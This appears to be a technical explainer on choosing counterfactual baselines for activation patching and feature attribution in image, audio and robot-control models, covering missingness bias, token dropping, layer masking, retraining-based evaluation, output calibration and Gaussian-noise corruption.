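# Choosing counterfactual baselines for interventions on images, audio and action inputs

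## How replacing an input or activation measures importance

Interpretability research tries to explain why a neural network produces the output it does. A network turns an input, such as a sentence, photograph or sound recording, into an output in many numerical steps. The intermediate numbers are its activations, and the parts that compute them are its components: layers, attention heads (units that move information between positions in the input) and single neurons. Recording the activations shows which ones vary with the output, but not which ones cause it. To find the causes, researchers intervene by replacing part of the input, or one component's activation, with something else. They then run the network again and measure how much the output changes.

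The baseline is whatever replaces the original. In a sentence, it can be another word. For an image, a recording or a robot's sensor readings, options include a constant, noise, a blurred copy, an average, content from a generative model and another real example. The choice matters because a part's measured importance is the difference between two outputs, and the baseline determines one of them.

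The logic of measuring importance by replacement comes from the statistics of experiments. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) wrote the effect of a treatment t on a unit u as Y_t(u) − Y_c(u), where Y is the measured response and c is the control condition. In Holland's words, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one, so one of the two responses is always unknown. Researchers can largely avoid this problem with neural networks by running the same network on the same input with and without the intervention, but they still have to choose c.

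### The three runs of activation patching

Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of the network into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the right continuation is "Paris". The researcher stores the activations.
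2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in", and the right continuation becomes "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run.

If the output of the patched run moves back towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the patched run for every layer or attention head shows where that information is.

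"Moves back towards" needs a number. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer:

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

The normalised effect compares the three runs on this scale:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

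An effect of 0 means that the patch did not change LD, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the clean preference. For example, if LD is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The effect can also fall below 0, if the patch pushes the model further towards "Rome", or exceed 1, if the patch raises LD above its clean value.

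Measuring a patch's effect by probability can hide negative effects, because probability cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". In their corrupted runs, the average probability of the original answer was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. They therefore missed an attention head that works against the right answer when they measured probability, but found it when they measured the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that probabilities depend exponentially on logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise both answers'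 logits equally, such as a head that favours names in general.

But it can rise when a patch simply damages the model, because damage tends to pull the two logits together. In the example above, a patch that broke the computation and left LD at 0 would score (0 + 2) / 6, or about 0.33, without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately.

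The same fraction works when the input is an image. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, studied how two vision-language models, which take an image and text together, read values off bar charts. Since a number can span several tokens, they scored whole answers by summing their tokens' log probabilities. They changed the height of one bar by one axis tick, then copied clean activations into the corrupted run, region by region. Restoring the area around the changed top of the bar gave an average effect of 0.78 in one model and 0.94 in the other. Restoring the body of the bar, which was identical in both charts, gave 0.33 and 0.49. The unchanged region probably has an effect because the image encoder mixes information across positions before the patch.

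In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a given object was present in an image. They corrupted the input by adding enough random noise to all the visual tokens (the vectors through which the image enters the model) to reduce accuracy to chance. Their score has the same numerator and denominator as above, but a score of zero corresponds to a model that receives a ruined image, whereas in Niu and colleagues' study it corresponds to a model that correctly reads a different chart.

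When the output is not a choice between words, a patch's effect can't be measured as the difference between two logits. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) patched two models that control robot arms and measured the error in the predicted movement instead. A useful patch lowers this error, so its effect is negative.

### Restoring a clean activation or inserting a corrupted one

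The three runs above put a clean activation into a corrupted run, but an experimenter can also put a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, even when the experiment involves no actual noise. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the component is necessary for it. For noising, the score becomes (LD_clean − LD_patched) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted), the share of the clean preference that the insertion destroys.

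Restoring a clean value in the corrupted run and inserting a corrupted value in the clean run can give opposite results about whether a component matters. Suppose components A and B feed a third, C, which responds only if both carry the clean signal. Restoring A or B alone in the corrupted run does nothing, because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If C instead responds to either signal, restoring A or B alone brings the behaviour back, while corrupting only one of them leaves it intact.

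This means an activation may hold relevant information even if restoring it alone leaves the output unchanged, because the information may affect the output only in combination with another activation. A common reading of such null results is therefore too strong. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, gives this reading when it uses the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts to explain that an unchanged output means the relevant information sits elsewhere. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron reads the combination. Denoising finds the neuron but misses the head, even though the circuit needs both.

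Noising has the opposite weakness. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that counterfactual tests systematically miss causes when several of them are each sufficient for the same effect. In real networks, some attention heads do little until a researcher disables another head, and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so the disabled head appeared to contribute less than a third of what it actually did.

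The choice between restoring and corrupting activations also matters when researchers test a whole circuit, a set of components that they believe carries out a task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run also lets clean information travel along connections outside the circuit. Corrupting every connection outside the circuit in a clean run prevents this. Both experiments test whether the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior, but they can give different results.

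*Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) describes copying activations in both directions between spoken and imagined speech, in models that decode speech from brain recordings. Decoding works better when people speak aloud than when they imagine speaking. Copying activations from spoken into imagined speech tests whether a layer is sufficient to improve decoding, and copying them from imagined into spoken speech tests whether the layer is necessary for the better performance.

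### Input baselines and activation baselines

An input baseline replaces part of the network's input, which affects every later computation. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists the main varieties. The experimenter can set the missing features to a default such as grey pixels, draw them at random from the whole dataset, or draw them from the values that are likely given the remaining features. An activation baseline replaces the output of one component and leaves the input unchanged. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a different input.

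Activation patching replaces both inputs and activations. The researcher first runs the model on the input baseline (the Colosseum prompt or the noisy image) to get the corrupted run, then either inserts activations from that run into the clean run or inserts clean activations into the corrupted run. A badly chosen input baseline therefore affects every patch, however carefully the researcher selects the components.

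*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeats the argument that taking activations from another input is better than using noise or constants, because a component then takes only values that it would really produce. This is a good reason, but it applies only to the component on its own. An activation from the Colosseum run, placed in an Eiffel Tower run, can still combine with the other activations in a way that no actual input would produce.

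The input baseline also determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that register the language of the prompt. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates those that select which fact to recall. Patching misses anything the two prompts have in common. For example, patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries will not find a component that registers "political leader", because both prompts activate it equally.

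When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" in the John and Mary sentences, they found one of the three heads known to copy the right name into the answer. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

### Why text has ready substitutes

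Text suits this kind of experiment because it consists of discrete units with known alternatives. For example, "The Colosseum" can replace "The Eiffel Tower". If the two names have the same number of tokens, every other word keeps its position, and the activations of the two runs line up one to one. The new prompt is an ordinary sentence like those in the model's training data. It also has a definite right answer, "Rome", which is needed to compute the logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with random noise instead, it had no such answer, so they used "Rome" from the word swap.

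The advantage has limits. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers have mostly studied artificial tasks in which one or a few tokens carry the relevant information. A corrupted prompt for studying how a model represents the order of two sentences has to reverse them, which changes the token at almost every position.

Deleting an object from a picture is harder than deleting a word from a sentence, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Many image networks require a complete grid of pixels, so something has to fill the hole. Researchers use black, a random colour, noise or a blurred copy, but Jain and colleagues see no clear justification for any of these. Single pixels also lack the kind of alternatives that names have. An object covers thousands of pixels, and a convincing replacement has to match the lighting,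 the shadows and whatever lies behind the object.

Researchers can look for a second image. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) paired a photograph of a puppy lying on grass with one of a goat lying on grass, although the backgrounds of such pairs still differ. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used mirror images, which keep the scene intact but only help when the answer is "left" or "right". In the chart study, a program drew the images, so it was easy to change one bar and nothing else. Each of these solutions depends on a special property of the task or the data.

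For sound, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, started from text. They took pairs of sentences, such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font" and the same sentence with "Open", and had a speech synthesiser read both aloud. This gives clean pairs of recordings, but it still works by substituting words. It would not help with an engine noise or a bird call, for which nobody has a list of equal-length alternatives.

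Wulff and Cangelosi made a similar choice with their robot models, changing the written instruction but not the camera images or the robot's joint readings. Choosing a baseline is particularly awkward for joint angles and motor commands, because zero is itself a position or an order to stay still and so can't represent a missing value. The effect of changing the instruction also depended heavily on the replacement. Both models reacted strongly when the researchers reversed a direction ("left" to "right") or deleted the instruction, but comparatively little when they named an object that was not in the scene.

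### A constructed example

A network simple enough to check by hand shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose it measures two properties of an image and computes

output = 2 × brightness + 3 × edge strength

Part A contributes the first term of the output and part B the second. The image has brightness 0.5 and edge strength 0.4, so A contributes 1.0, B contributes 1.2, and the output is 2.2. A part's effect is its contribution on the original image minus its contribution under the baseline.

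| Baseline | Brightness | Edge strength | Output under baseline | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Blur | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Darker matched photograph | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

With black as the baseline, both parts matter and B matters slightly more. Only B matters with blur, and only A matters with the darker photograph. Noise gives B a negative effect because it contains more edges than the image it replaces, so it adds edges when the experimenter meant to remove them. Every entry in the table is correct, and the network is the same throughout. A has zero effect under blur and noise because those two baselines leave brightness unchanged, so the zeros do not mean that the network ignores brightness.

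Normalising the scores does not solve the problem. Dividing B's effect by the total change in output gives 1.2 / 1.2 = 1 under blur and −1.5 / −1.5 = 1 under noise, so B gets the same score from two baselines that move the output in opposite directions. The fraction is also undefined when a baseline leaves the output unchanged. For example, a baseline with brightness 0.8 and edge strength 0.2 gives an output of 2.2, the same as the original image, so the denominator is zero even though A's effect is −0.6 and B's is 0.6. Niu and colleagues checked their chart pairs for near-zero denominators and found none.

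Restoring a clean value and inserting a baseline value have effects of the same size here because the two parts are added together. With the AND and OR arrangements described earlier, the sizes would differ, and the other direction would require a second table.

"Part A contributes 1.0" is thus incomplete because it omits the baseline. In full, a brightness of 0.5 rather than 0 raises the output by 1.0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* attributes to Jonathan Schaffer the view that all causal claims have this form, with four places: c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. For the darker photograph, c is a brightness of 0.5, c* is 0.2, e is an output of 2.2 and e* is 1.6. A's coefficient is 2 in every row of the table, but its effect is 2 × (0.5 − baseline brightness), which is undefined without a baseline.

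## Treating a region as missing: constant colours and dropped patches

Researchers who paint part of an image black usually want to know what the network would output if that part were absent, not if it were darker. Interpretability researchers call the absence of a feature from an input "missingness", and they most often imitate it with a black or grey patch.

A patch imitates a missing region imperfectly because it has properties of its own. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, separate three changes that masking an object causes: the object's content disappears, a new colour takes its place, and the outline of the mask appears in the image. The experimenter wants to measure only the loss of content.

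A constant can also have a meaning, as zero does for a robot's joint angles. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (*Distill*, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input, where a level of zero would be fatal.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline colour

Integrated gradients is an attribution method that requires a baseline image. It fades the baseline into the original image in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The attribution of pixel i is

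φ_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

where x is the original image, x′ is the baseline, f is the network's output for the chosen class, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the original). The integral averages the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the pixel's value. The gradient at the original image alone would be misleading. Once the network has ample evidence for a class, its output flattens, and small changes to an important pixel make almost no difference. Over all pixels, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), whatever the baseline.

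The factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero for every pixel that already has the baseline's value. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale therefore get no attribution, even if the network relies on them. A network with one input pixel and the output f = 1 − x detects darkness. For a black pixel (x = 0), a black baseline gives (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0, while a white baseline gives (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1. The baseline is meant to represent missing features, which should get no attribution, but with a black baseline the method can't distinguish a missing pixel from one that is really black.

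*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternatives on Inception V4, a convolutional image classifier. One baseline sets each pixel to the valid value furthest from its original. No pixel then gets zero attribution for matching the baseline, but the result still contains a lot of information about the image, so it represents absence poorly. Other options are a blurred copy, uniform random noise, and Gaussian noise centred on the image. A random baseline can match some pixels by accident, and the article addresses this by averaging the attributions over many draws. In a variant called expected gradients, the draws are real training images.

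To compare these baselines, the article ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified images by attribution, replaced the top-ranked ones and recorded how fast the logit of the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring them. In a second test, which replaced a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines performed about the same and only slightly better than random noise. The article names no best baseline. Its test could hardly have identified one, because the test also has to replace the removed pixels with something, and the result partly depends on whether that replacement matches the baseline.

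### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues gave the first systematic account of how such replacements affect a classifier, and named the effect missingness bias. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in random order, in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes at first, but once half of each image was blacked out, they had shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". For example, the network classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which a grid of scattered black squares resembles.

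Removing half an image should reduce accuracy to some extent, so the errors alone don't prove that the filler caused them. But the predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient squares first. Once they had masked a quarter of the image, most of the network's predictions had little to do with the image's content. The dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave similar results, but larger squares reduced the bias.

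Balasubramanian and Feizi found more direct evidence that the pattern matters. They measured ResNet-50's accuracy as they masked increasing amounts of the image, then averaged it over all masking levels. With black squares, the average was 0.181 when they removed squares at random and 0.340 when they removed the most salient first. Removing the most useful content first did less damage, probably because salient squares lie next to each other and form one connected region instead of being scattered across the image.

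This bias carries over into explanations. LIME, an attribution method, switches off random sets of image regions, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which regions are on. The linear model's weights are the attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, one for each way of setting red, green and blue to minimum or maximum. Across the 28 pairs of colours, the regions that LIME ranked highest overlapped little more than they would in random explanations.

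They also covered the top-ranked regions with black squares to see whether the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, it changed about equally often whether the ranking was random or came from LIME on the same network, on a copy trained with a different random seed, or on a different kind of network. The black squares did enough damage to hide any difference in the quality of the rankings.

### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

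A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token with a code for its position. Because the later layers accept any number of tokens, Jain and colleagues proposed deleting the tokens of the unwanted region before the first of these layers, so no filler is needed. If the region covers only part of a patch, the whole patch is still deleted.

With this method, a small vision transformer's predictions stayed evenly spread across classes as more of the image was removed, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME's explanations were identical under all eight colours because the computation used no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they were right. The removal test provides better evidence. Removing regions in the order of the transformer's own LIME ranking changed its predictions fastest,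 followed by the ranking from a copy with a different seed, while a random ranking had little effect.

Part of the improvement comes from the architecture. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of the transformer's input instead of dropping them, the transformer still showed much less missingness bias than ResNet-50. Dropping the patches reduced the bias further.

Is a shorter sequence really the same as an absent region? A model that has always seen a full set of tokens has never met a partial one. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, removed patches by blocking attention to their tokens, which has much the same effect as deleting them. They describe the partial inputs as "off-manifold", meaning unlike real data, and found that training with random masking was important for handling them properly. For models without such training,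 they fine-tune a copy g to reproduce the original model f's full-image predictions from random subsets of patches. The ideal copy satisfies

g(x_s) = E[f(x) | x_s]

where x_s is the set of visible patches. Its output is the average of f's predictions over all the images that contain those patches, weighted by how likely they are. This gives missingness an exact meaning: the region could contain anything consistent with the rest of the image. Nothing guarantees that an ordinary transformer with fewer tokens computes this average.

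Jain and colleagues tested whether their transformer needed such training by retraining it with half its tokens missing, and found that it behaved much like the original. Their result may differ from Covert and colleagues' because they counted how often the top class changed, whereas Covert and colleagues compared whole probability distributions, which can shift a good deal while the top class stays the same. Attribution scores usually depend on logits or probabilities, so the stricter test of comparing distributions matters more here. Some models avoid the problem because their training already varies the number of tokens. *Patch n' Pack* (2023) describes one such model, a vision transformer for images of any shape and resolution.

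The outline of the removed region is harder to eliminate, because the remaining tokens keep their position codes and a network could in principle infer the shape of the gap from them. Balasubramanian and Feizi still describe token dropping as completely insensitive to mask shape, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) treats it as free of missingness bias. Jain and colleagues' comparison of fill colours could not have detected a dependence on shape.

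### Masking every layer of a convolutional network

Convolutional networks have no tokens to drop, so Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking instead carries the mask through the network along with the image. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow band inside the mask's edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters' input has no sudden jump there. After the convolution, it keeps every value that depends on at least one visible input and discards the rest. Near the end, the network averages over only the visible positions instead of all of them.

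ResNet-50 with layer masking kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet with half of each image removed in random squares. On the earlier measure, black squares scored 0.181, grey squares 0.240 and layer masking 0.577. Layer masking still needs a small baseline, because its band of averages is invented content, but that content is local and resembles its surroundings.

The same researchers isolated the effect of the mask's shape. They hid objects behind masks with the objects' exact outlines, then cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the area and colour but destroyed the outline. When the outline was intact, the network lost much less accuracy on sunglasses and obelisks under black or grey masks than under layer masking. The outline evidently helped to identify the object, as did the colour, since sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.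 An experimenter who treated the blacked-out sunglasses as missing would wrongly conclude that the network had recognised them from the face around them. A mask can also make the network seem to use the background less than it does. When a prairie grouse's body was blacked out, the network often labelled it a "black grouse".

### Retraining on masked images

If masked images cause problems because the network wasn't trained on any, researchers can include them in training. The best-known version is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), by Hooker and colleagues, which evaluates attribution methods. It removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from both the training and test images, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. A larger fall indicates a better ranking. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, training ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out made its predictions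 change much less often when patches were removed, and made LIME's rankings for it distinguishable from random ones.

One drawback of retraining is that it produces a different network, and an explanation of that network may not hold for the original. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information and the original network uses only the first. An accurate attribution method ranks the first feature highest, but after that feature is removed, the retrained network learns to use the second and loses little accuracy. ROAR then gives the accurate method a poor score.

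The mask can also reveal the class. If an attribution method picks out the pixels of a bird, the hole is shaped like a bird, and a network trained on such images can learn to classify them by the shape of the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage and shows that the mask's shape alone can severely distort the score. Its alternative, ROAD, fills the hole with noisy interpolated values that make the mask harder to detect. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that smoothing an attribution map improved its ROAD score in most comparisons. Smoothing doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about the model. The improvement therefore suggests that the mask's shape still affects the score.

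Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid leakage by choosing the masks at random. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the network with one random patch set to zero in half of the training images. The mask M is then independent of the class C, so their mutual information I(C; M) is zero. They then delete each patch in turn and record the drop in the correct class's logit. The in-domain single deletion score is the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch, averaged over images. A score of 1 means that the attribution method ranks the patches in the same order as the logit drops.

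Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy on whole images only from 76.1% to 76.9%. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the single most damaging patch from each image, accuracy was 41.9% before fine-tuning and 54.0% after. At least 12 percentage points of the original drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliarity with the filler, not from the missing content. When they repeated the procedure with random noise and with a blurred patch as the filler, the resulting rankings of attribution methods correlated at 0.99 and 0.96 with the ranking under zeros. So the choice of filler matters much less once the network has trained on it, at least for ranking methods, though this doesn't show that the individual patches kept their order.

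The score is computed by deleting one patch at a time, so it misses information that two patches share. Most attribution methods also did badly on it. Among methods that work on any model, the best on ResNet-50 was integrated gradients with a uniform noise baseline, which reached only 0.25. It beat the zero baseline even though the test replaced patches with zeros.

### Correcting the outputs instead

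Retraining is expensive, and impossible for models that researchers can reach only through a company's interface. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model frozen and correct its outputs. They define the bias as the difference between how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs and on clean ones:

bias(f) = D_KL(P_masked ‖ P_clean) = Σ_c P_masked(c) × ln(P_masked(c) / P_clean(c))

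P(c) is the share of inputs that the model assigns to class c, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is 0 when the two are identical. If a model classifies half of the clean brain scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37.

Their method, MCal, takes the logits z of a masked input and replaces them with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a vector. It fits both so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the clean input. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. With m classes, MCal fits m² + m numbers, which is 20 for a brain scan dataset with four classes but just over a million for ImageNet's 1,000, where overfitting becomes a risk. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking,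 Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masked fraction.

They tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. On one of the three image datasets, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with the mean colour and 0.0088 with MCal. Blocking attention to the masked tokens, as Jain and colleagues did, reduced it only to 0.150, further evidence that token removal does not always work. Retraining did best on the brain scans, with a bias of 0.00067. MCal also improved accuracy at every level of masking, but a single correction for all levels usually did worse than retraining.

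The bias measure compares only the overall shares of the classes, so it misses errors that cancel out. A model that swapped its answers on equal numbers of healthy and diseased scans would score 0, meaning no bias. The measure can also penalise a model for reasonably answering "healthy" when the tumour is hidden. The accuracy results are therefore more convincing evidence for MCal.

Sridhar and colleagues give evidence that the logits of a masked input often retain enough information for a linear map to recover the clean prediction. They conclude more broadly that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output space, but they provide little evidence about the activations that produce those logits. MCal acts after the network's last layer, so it leaves every internal activation unchanged. Those activations do carry traces of the filler. Balasubramanian and Feizi show artefacts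 along the edge of a grey mask after ResNet-50's first block of layers.

Activation patching with a masked image as the corrupted run copies these activations, and MCal can't correct them. MCal also has a limited effect on the patching score. If all three runs get the same correction, b adds the same constant to each logit difference and cancels out of the normalised effect. W can change the score, but only by reweighting the logits. A separate correction for each masked fraction would not fit the patched run, because that run mixes activations from a masked and an unmasked image.

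### Blank images in vision-language models

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of removing the whole image from the input to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model from 2023 built on the language model Vicuna. When the image was simply left out, LLaVA did worse than Vicuna on multiple-choice questions that need no image, answering 39.8% correctly compared with Vicuna's 53.9%. LLaVA was also far more overconfident, with an average gap of 0.42 between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 0.20 for Vicuna. Omitting every visual token is the extreme case of token dropping, and here it put the model in a state that its training had not prepared it for.

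Kim and colleagues gave LLaVA an all-black or all-white image, or put zero vectors, random vectors or the embedding (the input vector) of a space or line break in place of the visual tokens. Most of these fillers did about as well as no image, and some reduced both accuracy and calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A small added network that predicts visual tokens from the question raised accuracy to 62.2% and cut the gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.04.

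That network is not a neutral baseline either. Kim and colleagues trained it on the right answers to similar questions, so its tokens may help with the task as well as supply the missing visual signal. The experiment tested only whether the tokens restore performance, not whether they represent the absence of an image. It does show that a blank image is a poor reference point for measuring what a picture contributes, because part of the measured effect would come from the model's response to the blank.

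## Gaussian noise as a corruption

Many patching studies corrupt images by adding Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a normal distribution) instead of blanking them out. The method comes from research on text. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used it to hide the subject of a factual sentence from a language model, then restored activations to see which ones let the model recall the fact again.

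In a vision-language model, the noise can go into the pixels, the embeddings of the image patches, or the visual tokens that enter the language model. This choice limits which parts of the model patching can study. Pixel noise affects both the vision encoder, which turns the image into tokens, and everything after it. Noise added to the visual tokens leaves the encoder's activations the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching can only trace effects within the language model.

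### The scale of the noise

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* measured the standard deviation σ of the model's token embeddings over a body of text, added noise with a standard deviation of 3σ, and repeated each run with ten noise samples. Many later studies kept the factor of three. Such noise can reduce the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), adding noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" in the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

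A simplified calculation shows why the scale matters. Suppose the numbers in an embedding x have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher adds independent noise that is k times as large:

x̃ = x + kσz, where z ~ N(0, 1)

Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation kσ to zero-mean values with standard deviation σ raises their variance from σ² to (1 + k²)σ². Their typical size therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + k²), and their correlation with the original values falls to 1/√(1 + k²).

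| Noise scale k | Correlation with the original | Growth in typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10.05 |

Weak noise leaves most of the information in place, so the corrupted run hardly differs from the clean one, while strong noise hides the information but produces inputs unlike any in the network's training data. Additive noise always involves this trade-off, because the correlation between the clean and noisy vectors is the reciprocal of the factor by which the noise increases the vector's size. Many networks rescale each vector, which reduces the excess size, but after strong noise the vector still points in a mostly random direction.

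LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens, whereas the subject of a sentence has only a few. If the noise is independent in each token, averaging over all 576 reduces its standard deviation from 3σ to 3σ/√576, or 0.125σ. Attention heads compute weighted averages over tokens, so a property that most of the tokens share, such as overall brightness, could survive noise that hides a small object.

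Researchers can also set or check the noise scale by its effect on accuracy. Noise at 3σ reduced accuracy to chance in Liu and colleagues' tests. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used much milder pixel noise, set for each model to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Neither test shows that the noise removed all visual information, because a model at chance on questions about objects might still be able to tell day from night.

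### Noise and word swaps compared in text

Zhang and Nanda ran the controlled comparison that later image studies cite when they discuss the choice of corruption. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal numbers of tokens and different answers. GPT-2 XL gave the right answers an average probability of 49%. They corrupted the subject of each prompt either with noise at 3σ or by swapping in the subject of its partner. Then they restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. (An MLP layer processes each token position separately.)

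The effect had a clear peak near layer 16 under noise, but this peak barely stood out under word swaps, whether the effect was measured by probability or logit difference. In repeated comparisons with different numbers of neighbouring layers, the peak was two to five times higher under noise.

Part of this gap may be harmless. Noise also hides the properties the two subjects share, which patching after a swap misses, so restoring an activation can recover more after noise than after a swap.

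Zhang and Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 small are harder to explain this way. They used the sentences in which John gives something to Mary, and either corrupted the second "John" with noise or replaced it with "Mary". They counted an attention head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, they detected none of the three heads that copy the right name into the answer with noise, and one with name swaps. With noise, they detected two of the four heads that stop the model from copying the repeated name, and with swaps, three.

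Gaussian noise detected both heads that work against the right answer, while swaps missed one. This is because the right answer's probability stayed higher under noise, at 0.13 on average, and so had more room to fall.

Their evidence that noise breaks the model's internal workings comes from three observations:

- One head in the first layer helps the model notice that a name occurs twice. With noise, patching marked this head as harmful when they measured probability. The head reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.
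- On clean sentences, the name-copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". A swap kept this pattern and exchanged the names. Noise left attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.
- After a swap, restoring the heads that guide the name-copying heads fully recovered the clean preference, with a normalised effect of 1.04. After noise, the same repair reached only 0.49.

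From the last result, a researcher who had used only noise would conclude that the guiding heads account for about half of the effect. Zhang and Nanda suspect that corrupted information also reaches the name-copying heads by other routes, so repairing one route isn't enough, though they call their evidence tentative.

They also tested sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a year after 1745. Noise and swaps identified mostly different heads, and only the results from swaps agreed well with earlier research on this task. Under noise, one head appeared helpful when measured by probability but harmful when measured by logit difference.

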